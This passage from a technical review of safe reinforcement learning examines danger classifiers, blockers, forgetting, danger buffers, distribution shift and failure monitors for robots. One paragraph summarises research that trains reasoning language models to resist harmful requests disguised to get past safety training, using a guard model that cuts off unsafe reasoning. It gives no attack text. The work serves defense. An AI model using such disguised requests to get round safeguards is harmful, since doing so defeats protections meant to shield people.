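Anisimov and colleagues warn that a filter that overrides unsafe actions may hide forgetting in the policy instead of preventing it. The Pong agent, for example, caused no catastrophes under the blocker but kept attempting them.

A filter also hides information the classifier needs, because once an action is blocked, nobody finds out whether it would have been fatal. Suppose a filter has the 1% error rates from the earlier base-rate example. Out of a million actions, it blocks 990 of the 1,000 fatal ones and 9,990 harmless ones. If its substitute actions are all safe, the only catastrophes on record are the ten it missed.

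Those ten are valuable examples, because they show where the classifier is wrong, but each one cost a catastrophe. The 10,980 blocked actions are a harder problem, and each simple way of labelling them has a flaw:

- Leaving them out gives the classifier no new examples of the dangers it already catches, so it has to rely on old ones.
- Labelling them all as dangerous makes 91% of these labels wrong, and the classifier learns to repeat its own false alarms.
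- Labelling them by what happened next makes all 990 fatal actions look safe, so the next version of the classifier learns to let them through.

Intrinsic fear labels states by their outcome, which works because it never overrides the agent's actions. The same rule can produce misleading labels when a filter does override them. Ju and colleagues label their walking robot's states by whether it stays up while the filter corrects its movements, so a posture that would lead to a fall without correction can be labeled "safe". That label is correct as long as the filter keeps correcting the robot, but a classifier that fully learned it would stop triggering the correction, and the robot would start falling again. The old unsafe examples that Ju and colleagues keep in training help counteract this.

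A person can avoid the problem by judging the action itself. In the Pong experiment, the person labelled each action before it took effect, so a blocked action still became a danger example. These labels stopped when the blocker replaced the person.

Interventions can also cause failures. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied a filter that steers a simulated robot arm away from objects it must not touch. In one task, the arm had to pick up an onion that stood near some bottles. The filter repeatedly pulled the gripper away from the bottles, and therefore from the onion, until the robot ran out of time. Over ten tasks, the filter reduced one robot model's average success rate from 66.0% to 49.1%. Failures recorded while such a filter is running include both the policy's mistakes and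 the filter's, so a classifier trained on them could learn to treat a harmless approach to the onion as the start of a failure.

Cui and colleagues therefore left the policy in control while they collected data. The filter computed a correction at each step, but the system only recorded it, so whatever happened next resulted from the policy's own actions. This recovers the labels that blocking removes, but it requires letting accidents happen, which is acceptable in a simulator. Because the corrections are never applied, the data also can't be used to tell whether they would have worked.

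### How little is known about forgetting in the classifier

None of these experiments measured whether a danger classifier forgets, though there is a sound argument that it could. If the classifier trains on random batches of recent experience, danger states become as diluted in its training data as in the policy's. With one catastrophe per million steps, a danger state would appear only once in thousands of updates. This argument does not show how quickly the classifier would get worse at recognizing danger, or whether it would get much worse at all.

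Lipton and colleagues write that their classifier never forgets danger states, because catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep them. This claim is about what the algorithm stores. They did not test the classifier on early danger states later in training. In Adventure Seeker, all of their agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. This is encouraging, but the result depends on both the policy and the classifier. If a policy reliably avoids the edge, we can infer little from its lack of deaths about what the classifier would output there.

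Ju and colleagues keep separate buffers to prevent forgetting. Their comparison of design choices varied how far ahead the classifier looks but did not include a version with a single buffer, so their results can't show how much forgetting the second buffer prevents.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of a failure predictor over time. It tested a monitor for robot arms that learned from one task and then stayed frozen while the robot switched to another task and another version of its policy. The monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one 62% of the time on the original task and 53.6% of the time after the switch, where chance is 50%. Because the monitor's weights had not changed, the drop came from distribution shift, meaning situations it had never learned about, rather than from forgetting.

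Jadhav and colleagues also built a version of their monitor that keeps learning and gradually gives less weight to old runs. It could forget, but they scored it only on the conditions that followed each change, so losing the ability to predict failures on the first task would not have lowered its score.

A classifier's output for a known danger can drop without any forgetting, because the correct probability falls as danger becomes rarer. Suppose a certain posture is 99 times as common among danger states as among safe ones. If one state in 200 is dangerous, the correct probability of danger for that posture is 33%. If the agent improves until only five states in a million are dangerous, the correct probability is about 0.05%. A classifier trained on the agent's natural mix of states should lower its output this far, but it may still rank the posture above every safe one. If it had forgotten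 the danger, it would lose that ranking.

To measure forgetting, researchers would have to set aside danger states from early in training and test the classifier on them at intervals as the policy improves. They would also need to train two copies of the classifier alongside the same agent, one only on recent experience and the other on old danger examples as well. Because the policy would be the same for both copies, a difference in how well they ranked the early danger states would show forgetting in the classifier itself.

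## Keeping old danger examples in training

The usual way to keep danger states in a classifier's training data is to store them permanently in a separate danger buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Every batch then contains danger states, however well the agent behaves. But the classifier trains repeatedly on the same few examples, and some of their labels are based on how an earlier version of the agent behaved.

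### A fixed share of every batch

The intrinsic fear algorithm of Lipton and colleagues takes half of each classifier batch from the danger buffer, so a batch of 32 always contains 16 danger states. If catastrophes happen once per million steps, a danger state appears in random batches from an ordinary replay buffer about once in 6,250 updates. The danger buffer supplies danger states 100,000 times as often, and this rate stays the same even if the agent goes another hundred million steps without a catastrophe.

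Lipton and colleagues can keep every danger state because catastrophes are rare. Suppose an Atari agent has 1,000 catastrophes in 100 million steps, and the fear radius is 5. The danger buffer then holds 5,000 states. In a standard DQN, a state is four small greyscale images, or about 28 kilobytes, so the buffer takes up about 140 megabytes. Keeping every image from the 100 million steps would take about 700 gigabytes. An agent that has a catastrophe every 50 steps fills the danger buffer much faster, because one step in ten is a danger state. But its recent experience also contains plenty of danger, so designers can discard some old examples without running short.

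The safe buffer is harder to store than the danger buffer because nearly every state the agent visits goes into it. The pseudocode sets no limit on either buffer, so on a long run designers have to choose which safe states to drop. If they keep only the latest million, the classifier may forget what older safe places look like and raise false alarms when the agent returns to them. A random sample of the whole history avoids this but contains few recent states. After 100 million steps, only 1% of the sample comes from the latest million.

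Reserving a fixed share of each batch for danger does not fix the share of each kind of danger. If 99% of the stored catastrophes in Cart-Pole are falls to the left, an example of any of the other three kinds appears only about once every six updates. That is far better than once in thousands, but each further fall to the left makes the other kinds rarer. Designers who can tell the kinds apart could give each its own share of the batch.

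### The two-buffer design for a walking robot

Ju and colleagues use the same idea for the classifier that guards their simulated four-legged robot. They keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers, and draw 20% of each batch from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one. They separate the buffers because the policy keeps changing and because unsafe examples are much rarer than safe ones. They describe the unsafe buffer as a long-term memory that should prevent forgetting, reduce false negatives and help the classifier in unfamiliar conditions.

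Unsafe examples make up 80% of the batch but a smaller share of the total weight, because Ju and colleagues give less weight to states further from the fall. If the unsafe examples are spread evenly over a 25-step horizon, they carry about 70% of the weight. This still pushes the classifier's output further towards danger than equal sampling would. Ju and colleagues also expect the unsafe buffer to help keep the predicted probabilities accurate, but a batch with so many unsafe examples makes the raw output too high for everyday walking.

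None of their experiments isolates the effect of the buffer or varies the 80% share. This includes the experiments in the appendix, which compare the classifier with SafeFall and with a version that takes only the state as input.

The published settings also omit the size of the unsafe buffer. A fixed share guarantees that every batch contains unsafe examples, but if the buffer is small and new failures replace old ones, the oldest kinds of failure can still disappear from it.

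### Replaying catastrophes to the agent itself

A simpler approach is to skip the classifier and train the agent on its old catastrophes more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this and found that it did not improve on a standard DQN, which led them to conclude that a danger zone seemed necessary. But their paper covers the experiment in two sentences, gives no numbers and does not say how much more often they sampled the catastrophes.

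It also doesn't specify whether the catastrophes came from a permanent store. If they came from the ordinary replay buffer, the method would have had no catastrophes to replay once newer experience had overwritten the last one, and it would have failed for the same reason as the standard DQN.

Even with a permanent store, replaying only the final step teaches the network little about the steps before it. In Adventure Seeker, a stored fall might show that moving right from 0.99 ends the episode. To avoid the drop, the agent also needs an accurate estimate for moving left from 0.99, but an agent that always moves right has almost no recent experience of moving left. Because the two estimates share weights, lowering the one for moving right may also lower the one for moving left, so the agent still has no reason to turn back.

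Frequent replay also distorts the values that the network learns. At 0.98, a step to the right ends in a fall about 16% of the time, and a step to the left about 0.14%. If training replays each fall 100 times as often as each other step, the network learns as if these rates were 95% and 12%. It still rates moving left as better, but it greatly underestimates the value of being at 0.98. A classifier trained on extra danger examples similarly overestimates the probability of danger, but designers can correct its output if they know the base rate.

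The result is therefore weak evidence that the danger zone is what matters. Intrinsic fear differs from the replay method in at least three other ways: a separate network, a permanent store and, in Adventure Seeker, a penalty of up to 40 on top of the lost reward. A cleaner test would replay the last five steps before each catastrophe to the DQN from a permanent store, once with the penalty and once without. Another test would run intrinsic fear with a fear radius of 1 to see the effect of shrinking the zone.

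Recent work with language models suggests that replaying the start of a failure can help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained models that write out their reasoning before answering. Harmful requests, especially those disguised to get past safety training, can make this reasoning dangerous. A separate guard model labels each token (a word or part of a word) as safe or unsafe. After two unsafe tokens in a row, the system cuts the reasoning off at the first one and stores the request and the reasoning up to that point. The model later continues from the stored text and earns a reward if its final answer is safe.

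A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave safe answers to 91.3% of disguised harmful requests in one test. The same learning method without the stored text reached 70.5%, and a method that used a fixed set of unsafe beginnings reached 74.9%. In a harder test, where the reasoning drifts towards harm too gradually to notice easily, the three methods reached 23.5%, 3.0% and 2.0% respectively. The model still answered 96.4% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusals.

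The policy learns from this buffer, but the guard model that acts as the danger classifier does not. Zhang and colleagues limit the buffer's size and discard the oldest entries first, so that the policy does not practise on mistakes it no longer makes. The system uses ordinary requests only when the buffer is empty, which implies that each entry leaves the buffer after use. The buffer therefore holds recent failures and keeps no long-term record of old ones.

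The important difference from the DQN experiment may be that the model acts again from the stored point and can find a way out, whereas the DQN only trained again on an outcome that had already happened. A language model can restart from any stored text, and a simulator can often restart from a stored state, but nobody can restart a physical robot from the middle of a fall.

### Training on the same examples again and again

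A permanent danger buffer makes the classifier train on a few examples many times. Suppose an agent has 20 catastrophes before it learns to avoid them, and the buffer stores five danger states from each, or 100 in total. If each update draws 16 danger states and 16 safe states, then over a million updates the classifier trains on each danger state 160,000 times. If the safe buffer holds a million states, the classifier trains on each safe state only 16 times. The five states from one catastrophe are also very similar, so in effect there are 20 danger examples, each repeated 800,000 times.

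A neural network trained repeatedly on the same 20 accidents can memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Its error on the stored danger states then falls almost to zero, but it misses a new accident that looks slightly different. A low training error therefore doesn't show that the classifier will recognise new danger.

Memorisation can also remove the outputs between 0 and 1 that seem to help an agent learn. These outputs arise in Adventure Seeker because the same position can be in both buffers, but with camera images, hardly any two states are identical. A large network can learn to use an irrelevant detail to tell a dangerous moment from a nearly identical safe one. It then outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the agent gets no gradual warning.

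Repetition can be harmless, because once the classifier gives a stored state an output close to 1, training on it again barely changes the weights. All the intrinsic fear agents in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs, so each danger buffer can have held only about 70 states. That was enough because the danger there is simple and depends only on how close the player is to an edge. Twenty accidents would cover much less of what can go wrong for a car in traffic. Lipton and colleagues do not report testing their classifier on danger states held out of training.

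The simplest check is to hold back some catastrophes and test the classifier on them. Designers have to hold back whole catastrophes, because if four states from a fall are in training and the fifth is in the test, the classifier can pass by remembering that fall. With only 20 catastrophes, holding back even five removes a quarter of them from training. Designers can instead train several classifiers, each with a different group of catastrophes left out, and use the results to choose the settings for a final classifier that trains on all 20.

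Designers can also train the classifier less often. Updating it once every 100 steps cuts the 160,000 repetitions over a million steps to 1,600. When the policy changes at every step, Mani and colleagues update their network, which predicts the number of steps until a failure, much less often than the policy. They did this to keep the agent's training stable, but it also reduces repetition.

Another safeguard is to penalise a classifier whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. Ju and colleagues include this penalty and one on large weights, and they combine the predictions of five separately trained networks. The penalty on sharp changes encourages the classifier to flag postures very similar to a stored dangerous one. They did not test how much any of these measures contributes.

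### Labels that go out of date

A permanent buffer also keeps labels that reflect the agent's past behaviour. A deep lean that made a walking robot fall when it was clumsy may be a normal part of turning once it is skilled, but because danger examples fill a fixed share of each batch, the robot's later success can't outweigh the old label.

Suppose the danger buffer holds 5,000 states, and 500 of them show a deep lean. The robot then learns to lean safely and does so a million times. If the safe buffer holds 100 million states, safe deep leans make up 1% of it, while deep leans make up 10% of the danger buffer. In batches that are half danger and half safe, the classifier's output for a deep lean settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. Only about one lean in 2,000 led to a fall, and all of those falls happened early on. At that output, the penalty would discourage a movement that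 the robot now performs safely, or a filter would block it. An ordinary random batch would correct the classifier quickly but would also let it forget the real dangers.

Some danger labels stay correct as the agent improves. Mani and colleagues give the example of driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which is unsafe whatever the driver's policy. Dead ends, usually the last few states before an accident, also stay dangerous however skilled the agent becomes, as long as its body and surroundings stay the same. Labels for earlier states are more likely to go out of date, because a better agent has time to recover from those states. Designers could permanently keep the last few steps before each catastrophe and replace the earlier ones as the agent improves, but neither Lipton and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues tested this.

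Keeping old labels can also be useful when they are wrong for the current agent, because the policy may later forget how to recover from a deep lean. The old label would then be correct again, and a classifier that kept it could flag the lean before the first new fall, while one that had learned to treat the lean as safe for the skilled robot would not. This protection makes the agent more cautious, so its value depends on how harmful a fall is and how much the policy is still changing. It has little value once the policy has stopped learning.

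When a person labels proposed actions, as in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the labels depend less on the agent's skill. A safety critic can recompute its estimates for stored states as the policy changes.

### Choosing what to keep

Keeping every danger state best protects the classifier against forgetting, but it also keeps the most outdated labels. Discarding the oldest examples first removes more of those labels but makes forgetting more likely.

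Mani and colleagues stored past runs in a fixed-size buffer that drops the oldest runs when it is full. Training only on runs by the current policy would have required many new runs, and many new accidents, after every policy change. Training on the agent's whole history would have included policies too different from the current one. In their tests, the agent performed better with a network that learned from several past policies than with one that learned only from the current policy. They attribute the improvement to the network's wider coverage of states and steadier predictions. However, they did not compare it with a network that learned from the whole history, so the result supports keeping some old data but not dropping the oldest.

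Their agents also failed often. In one navigation task, the agent incurred a safety cost on about 1.5% of its training steps, so even a buffer of recent runs contained thousands of unsafe states. If catastrophes occurred once per million steps, a buffer of recent runs would eventually discard nearly every danger example.

Training on the newest data can do harm when an agent is doing badly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied agents that plan their movements inside a safe set, the region that a trained neural network classifies as safe. The agents learned first from demonstrations of reaching a goal and of hitting obstacles, then from their own attempts. With too few demonstrations, the early attempts usually missed the goal, and training on these failures shrank the safe set. After 50 updates in one task, the set had almost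 vanished, and the agent stayed at its starting point.

The remedy, called optimistic forgetting, drops the latest 25 episodes if the average return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below 0.5. In a task where the agent steers around a block, this reduced the number of demonstrations needed from 125 to 25. In a harder version, where the agent controls its acceleration instead of its velocity, 125 demonstrations were now enough, whereas no number had been enough before.

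A danger classifier could have the same problem. If a bad version of the policy has accidents all over the environment, the danger buffer fills with states from ordinary places, and the improved agent may then be too cautious to go anywhere. But optimistic forgetting would be risky for the danger buffer. If a robot meets its first wet floor and slips repeatedly, its reward drops and the rule discards every example of slipping. The method suited the navigation tasks because the demonstrations, including the collisions, stayed in the data. Quessy and colleagues also measured its benefit by reward, which depends on how quickly the agent reaches the goal and does not directly count collisions.

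The most direct comparison of rules for dropping data comes from robot arms that learn under supervision. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius in which a person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail. The robot then learns to imitate the good parts of these runs. In two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging a tool on a hook, the system collected more than 3,000 and 1,600 runs. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs and tried five rules for choosing which ones to drop first:

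| Runs dropped first | Why the rule might work |
|---|---|
| Fewest interventions | The remaining runs have the most corrections and difficult moments |
| Most interventions | Runs without help show better behaviour |
| Oldest | Later policies behave better |
| Newest | Earlier, weaker policies reached a wider range of situations |
| Random | The remaining runs are a balanced mix |

Dropping the runs with the fewest interventions was the only method that did as well as keeping everything, and it sometimes did slightly better. The policy also needed half as much training to reach a 90% success rate. A run's age was a poor guide to its value because useful examples came from every stage.

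Sirius trained a policy, but its memory rule may suit a danger classifier even better. Liu and colleagues put the last 15 robot actions before each intervention, about two seconds, in a separate class and gave them zero weight in training, because the robot should not copy the behaviour that made the person step in. A danger classifier with a fear radius of 15 needs exactly these states as its danger examples. The memory rule keeps the runs with the most interventions, which contain the most danger examples, and drops runs that mostly contain routine safe behaviour. However, the person always rescued the robot, so these examples are near misses, and a run with no interventions may still contain a danger that the person overlooked.

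Liu and colleagues also varied how much the interventions counted in training. The policy did best when interventions made up half of the total weight. Liu and colleagues suggest that too small a share wastes the interventions and too large a share reduces the variety of the data. This result gives some support to the equal split in intrinsic fear over the 80% danger share that Ju and colleagues use, but the best share for imitating a person's corrections may not be the best for predicting accidents.

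### Protecting weights instead of examples

An alternative to storing examples is to limit changes to the weights that matter most for old behaviour. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. When the agent finishes a task, EWC saves the network's weights and estimates how important each one is. During later training, it adds a penalty for each weight:

penalty = ½ · strength · importance · (new weight − saved weight)²

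Moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.1 incurs the same penalty as moving a weight of importance 1 by 0.2. EWC estimates a weight's importance by measuring how strongly a small change in it would affect the probabilities of the actions the agent took. After that, EWC needs only the saved weights and their importance, so it doesn't have to keep the old experience.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* compares this approach with experience replay, which mixes old and new experience in the policy's training. In one test, a simulated two-legged runner loses a leg or gets it back every million steps and must stay below a speed limit throughout. The paper also introduces Safe EWC, which adds a safety penalty to EWC by subtracting five times the safety cost from the reward. The costs in the table count steps above the speed limit, averaged over each visit to a task,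 and forgetting is the reward lost on returning to a task, as a share of the range of rewards:

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Experience replay forgot the least, but it had learned little to begin with. Its safety cost was low for the same reason, since a runner that barely moves can't exceed the speed limit. Safe EWC forgot almost as little and earned three times the reward.

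Weight protection (EWC) alone hardly improved safety and did not reduce forgetting on this test. The large improvement came when the safety penalty was added. The paper does not test that penalty without EWC, so we can't tell how much EWC contributed. In another test, a robot arm does household tasks and must avoid tipping a coffee mug. Safe EWC reduced the safety cost to 25,000, from about 112,000 for the standard agent, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, compared with the standard agent's 89%.

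Experience replay ran out of memory on the robot arm and on a four-legged robot, and the paper gives this as a reason to prefer weight protection. Memory is hardly a problem for a danger buffer. Each state of the four-legged robot is 105 numbers, so 5,000 danger states would take about 4 megabytes. Even all 8 million states in the full sequence of tasks would take only about 7 gigabytes, and the computer had 256 gigabytes, so the failure may have more to do with the implementation than with replay itself. The poor reward under replay is also less of a concern, because a danger buffer adds old examples to the classifier's training and doesn't change the policy's batches.

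EWC would also be awkward to apply to a danger classifier. It requires a clear boundary between tasks, but an agent that gradually learns to avoid accidents doesn't have one. The paper estimates each weight's importance from the last episode of each task, which is also a problem if a skilled agent's last episode contains no danger. EWC can then give low importance to the weights used to recognise danger, so later training can change them freely.

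The paper suggests combining the two methods by protecting the weights that matter for safety and replaying safety-critical states. For a danger classifier, designers could estimate each weight's importance from the danger buffer instead of from the latest episode. They would still have to keep the old danger examples, at least until they had made that estimate.

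## Coping with new states as the agent improves

A danger buffer can preserve every accident an agent has had, but it contains nothing from places the agent has yet to reach. Suppose designers train a danger classifier while a walking robot still shuffles across flat ground, and the robot then learns to run and climb stairs. Three things change for the classifier:

- New states appear. The robot reaches speeds and postures that no stored example resembles.
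- Danger becomes rarer. The robot used to fall once in 1,000 steps and now falls once in a million.
- The same state carries a different risk. A deep lean used to end in a fall half the time, and now the robot nearly always recovers from it.

These changes usually happen together, but they need different fixes. If danger has only become rarer, designers can adjust the classifier's output for the new base rate without retraining it. If a familiar state has become safer, its old label is out of date, but the agent produces a new one each time it visits. A state that nobody has visited has no label, so neither fix works there.

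Replay can't fill this gap. In Adventure Seeker, the game set on a hill with a drop at each end, suppose every fall so far was off the top and no player has gone below position 0.2. A rule that labels only positions above 0.96 as dangerous fits every stored state perfectly, but so does a rule that also includes positions below 0.04. Repeating those states in training can't show which rule is right. The rules disagree at 0.02, where a few steps to the left end in a fall. The network's answer there depends on its design and starting weights, because the stored states contain no evidence about that edge.

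### How many samples the theory asks for

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse an agent does when it learns under penalties from a trained classifier that makes mistakes, rather than from a perfect one. The comparison applies the correct penalties to both agents.

Each mistake changes the penalty for one step by at most the fear factor λ. If the classifier is wrong about a given share of the states the agent visits, the average loss per step is therefore at most about λ times that share, up to a constant factor. The proof then takes a limit on the share of mistakes from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ:

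error ≤ 3,200 · (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

N is the number of training samples. VC, the VC dimension, measures the model's complexity as the largest number of states for which it can reproduce every possible combination of danger and safe labels. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a target error of 0.01, the formula requires 3,200 × 1,000 / 0.01 samples, or 320 million. The δ term hardly matters here, since 95% confidence adds only 3 to the 1,000.

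With the fear factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, where no reward exceeds 1, an error of 0.01 gives a loss of about 0.4 per step. With the 0.5 that Lipton and colleagues used for the Atari games, the loss is about 0.005 per step.

The formula has to hold for the worst possible problem, so its figure of 320 million samples is not a forecast. Even for a rule with one threshold at each end of the hill, which has a VC dimension of 2, the formula gives about 1.6 million samples. In practice, the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, and the Pong blocker of Saunders and colleagues learned from about 20,000 observations.

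The formula also overstates how quickly the error falls. The error can fall in proportion to 1/N only if some version of the model makes no mistakes. In Adventure Seeker, every version makes some mistakes because the same position sometimes comes before a fall and sometimes doesn't. The error therefore falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

Overall error is also a poor measure of how well a classifier detects rare danger, even when it is as low as 1%. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, guaranteeing that the classifier catches at least half of the dangerous states requires an overall error below 0.05%, which takes 6.4 billion samples by the same formula.

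The theorem also covers agents that plan with a smaller discount factor, which makes fewer future mistakes add up. This rarely helps. Suppose the classifier's mistakes cause a loss of 0.4 per step at a discount factor of 0.99. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 cuts that loss to 0.04 but adds a loss of 0.9 from short-sightedness. Lipton and colleagues likewise conclude that the agent should keep its normal discount factor unless the classifier is very poor.

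### The extra term for changed behaviour

The formula assumes that the training samples come from the states the agent will visit under the finished classifier, when in practice they come from visits under an earlier version. The extra term that Lipton and colleagues add in their appendix covers the difference:

error on new visits ≤ error on old visits + Σ |new share − old share|

The sum runs over all states and compares how often each policy visits them. For continuous states, it becomes an integral. Suppose the improved agent spends 10% of its time in new states and divides the rest as before. The new states contribute 0.1 to the sum, and the old states, which have lost a tenth of their visits, contribute another 0.1. The limit on the error rises from 0.01 to 0.21. This limit is somewhat pessimistic, since even a classifier that was wrong about every new state would have an error of about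 0.11. But the extra term does not depend on N, so more samples of the old behaviour would not reduce it.

Even if the policy changes slowly enough to keep the term small, the formula requires a full set of samples from each version of the policy. But intrinsic fear can change its policy after every turn, which leaves one new state per version. Its buffers combine states from thousands of versions, and the earliest versions may behave very differently from the latest even if no single update changed much.

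The theorem also assumes that states are sampled in the proportions in which the agent visits them, but intrinsic fear fills half of every batch with danger states. This difference does limited harm by itself. If a classifier has an error of 1% on balanced batches, its miss rate and false alarm rate average 1%, so neither can exceed 2%, and neither can its error on the mix of states the agent actually visits.

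The shortage of distinct examples is a bigger problem. A guarantee for balanced batches would need about 160 million danger states, sampled separately from the current policy. A danger buffer might hold 5,000, all from older policies, and reusing them adds no new samples. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm as Lipton and colleagues run it.

### Road Runner over time

Saunders and colleagues saw a blocker fail in this way in Road Runner, where they counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. The blocker had learned from 20,000 labelled frames collected at the start of the agent's training. For the first 16 million frames the death rate stayed very low, apart from a few brief spikes when the agent's reward fell. Then it rose almost to the rate of an agent with no blocker, which is one death every 200 frames.

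The agent had moved to states that looked unlike the blocker's training frames. The blocker's weights had not changed, so it had not forgotten anything. The failed blocker's average of 0.002 deaths per frame does not show the change because it combines a long safe period with a dangerous one. Anyone who judged the blocker after 10 million frames, 500 times as many as it had trained on, would have concluded that it worked.

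### Critics that misjudge untried actions

A classifier or safety critic can also face unfamiliar actions in a familiar state. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A filter uses a safety critic's ratings of the possible actions to adjust the task policy's chosen action.

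The usual method trains the critic alongside a safety policy whose only goal is to avoid spills. That policy may never grasp the bag. The critic therefore learns how safe the robot is when it behaves cautiously, but gets hardly any examples of the dragging and lifting that the task requires and that the critic must evaluate in use.

Nakamura and colleagues changed the training so that the task policy chose the actions in half the practice runs. These runs took place inside a learned model that predicts what the cameras will see next, so they caused no real spills. In the test, the arm grasped the closed end of the bag and attempted an unsafe diagonal lift. Without a filter, it always spilled the sweets. With a critic trained only on cautious actions, it moved erratically and spilled them in 20% of trials. With a critic trained on the mixed runs, the filter removed the unsafe part of the movement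 and the arm slid the bag along the table.

The paper plots ten runs per method, so 20% may be only two spills. The remedy also requires designers to have the task policy in advance and keep it fixed while the critic trains. An agent that is still learning will later choose actions that its current policy can't demonstrate.

Errors about untried actions also tend to be optimistic. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, point out that searching all possible actions for the least hazardous one leads a critic to underestimate the hazard. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true hazard of 0.5, and the critic's estimates are typically off by 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates will usually be around 0.35, so the state looks safer than it is, and the error spreads to the critic's estimates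 for earlier states. Keswani and colleagues avoid most of the problem by training the critic only on actions in the stored data.

### Disagreement before a mistake

If several critics train on the same data from different starting weights, their estimates should differ most where there is the least data. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, found signs of this. They trained a safety policy and its critics in simulation, froze them, and then let a new task policy explore. The safety policy took over whenever the critics' estimate of the risk exceeded a threshold.

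In a version of Cart-Pole where the cart has to reach set positions, every mistake happened while the safety policy was already in control, so the switch to it had come too late. In one typical failed episode, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, and their disagreement rose and fell as control passed between the two policies. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the task policy has a different aim and heads for states that the safety policy seldom visited in training.

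The quality of that earlier training mattered a lot. One of the four safety policies led to no mistakes in three exploration runs of 500,000 steps, while the worst led to more than 25. This fits the idea that gaps in experience cause the failures. But one episode can't show how often disagreement precedes a mistake, or how often it rises when nothing is wrong. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using disagreement to trigger an earlier switch, or continuing to train the safety policy during exploration, but they didn't test either idea.

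### New rounds of labelling

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for more rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour starts to shift. This can deal with all three changes, because the person judges the current agent in the states it now visits.

The total labelling time depends on how often the person returns. Suppose the person had labelled 20,000 Road Runner frames after every million frames of play. At the Pong labelling speed of 0.8 seconds per frame, each round would take about 4.4 hours, and 16 rounds would take 71 hours. Watching all 16 million frames at that speed would take 148 days. But if the agent's behaviour shifts just after a round, nearly a million frames can pass before the next one, and the agent would die about 5,000 times in that period if it died as often as it does without protection.

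A schedule based on unfamiliar states would close this gap if the system could recognise those states. Where the agent can safely wait, Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state and sending it to a person, who can decide later whether it was safe and so doesn't have to be constantly available. This would work better for an agent that works on files than for a robot that is losing its balance.

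### Reading an ensemble pessimistically

Ju and colleagues warn that a single classifier can be overconfident where it has little data. For their walking robot, they train five networks from different starting weights and average only the lowest two predictions, the most pessimistic 40%. If the networks put the chance of staying up at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the ordinary average is 0.75 and the pessimistic one is 0.50. The method is more cautious than an ordinary average only where the five predictions differ.

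In an example run, the networks disagreed most when the predicted safety dropped sharply, and the filter made most of its corrections at those moments. However, the share of unsafe episodes that the ensemble passed as safe rose from 8.0% on flat ground, where the networks had trained, to 17.6% on uneven ground. The rival predictor SafeFall had a similar increase in percentage points, from 16.8% to 24.8%. Ju and colleagues did not test their classifier without the ensemble.

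Keswani and colleagues use the smallest possible ensemble, two hazard critics, and take the higher of their two estimates. In the example with ten untried actions, if the critics' errors are independent, this raises the typical lowest estimate from about 0.35 to about 0.44. That is still too optimistic, because the true hazard is 0.5.

The networks' errors are often correlated because they share their training data and usually their design. If no stored run includes a fall off the bottom of the hill, all five networks may classify the bottom edge as safe with high confidence, so agreement doesn't prove that a state is familiar. An ensemble also can't detect that danger has become rarer, or that an old label no longer fits the agent, because its members all learn from the same outdated examples.

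Pessimism can also hurt performance on the task. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set a strict threshold for handing control to the safety policy, their Cart-Pole agents made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals.

### A monitor that keeps learning

The remaining option is to keep training the classifier while the agent is in use. Jadhav and colleagues do this with the updating version of their failure monitor for robot arms. The monitor reads the internal activity of the network controlling the arm and predicts whether the current run will fail. After each run, it learns from a single label, which is whether the run succeeded.

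Before deployment, a small network learns from a set of warm-up runs. Its hidden layers then stay fixed, and only the last layer, which turns 130 numbers into a risk score, continues to change. After every run, the monitor chooses the weights of this layer that minimise:

Σ ρ^age · (average squared error on the run) + a · (distance from the original weights)²

The error is the difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Averaging within each run prevents long runs from counting more than short ones. With ρ at 0.999, a run from 100 runs ago still has about 90% of its original weight. The second part anchors the monitor to the frozen version, so the two rank runs identically at first and diverge as evidence builds up. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the weights from growing. The monitor stores running totals instead of past runs,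 so its memory stays at 1 megabyte.

A separate rule adjusts the alarm threshold only after successful runs, because only those can contain a false alarm. The threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one. These steps balance when 10% of successful runs set off an alarm, which is the target. When Jadhav and colleagues let failed runs move the threshold as well, it climbed so high that the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the normal rule.

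For the main test on physical robots, they replayed 434 recorded runs by four control networks. After each monitor had learned one task, the recordings switched without warning to another task or another version of the control network. The table gives how often a monitor scored a failed run above a successful run of the same task, where guessing gives 50%:

| Period | Frozen monitor | Updating monitor |
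|---|---|---|
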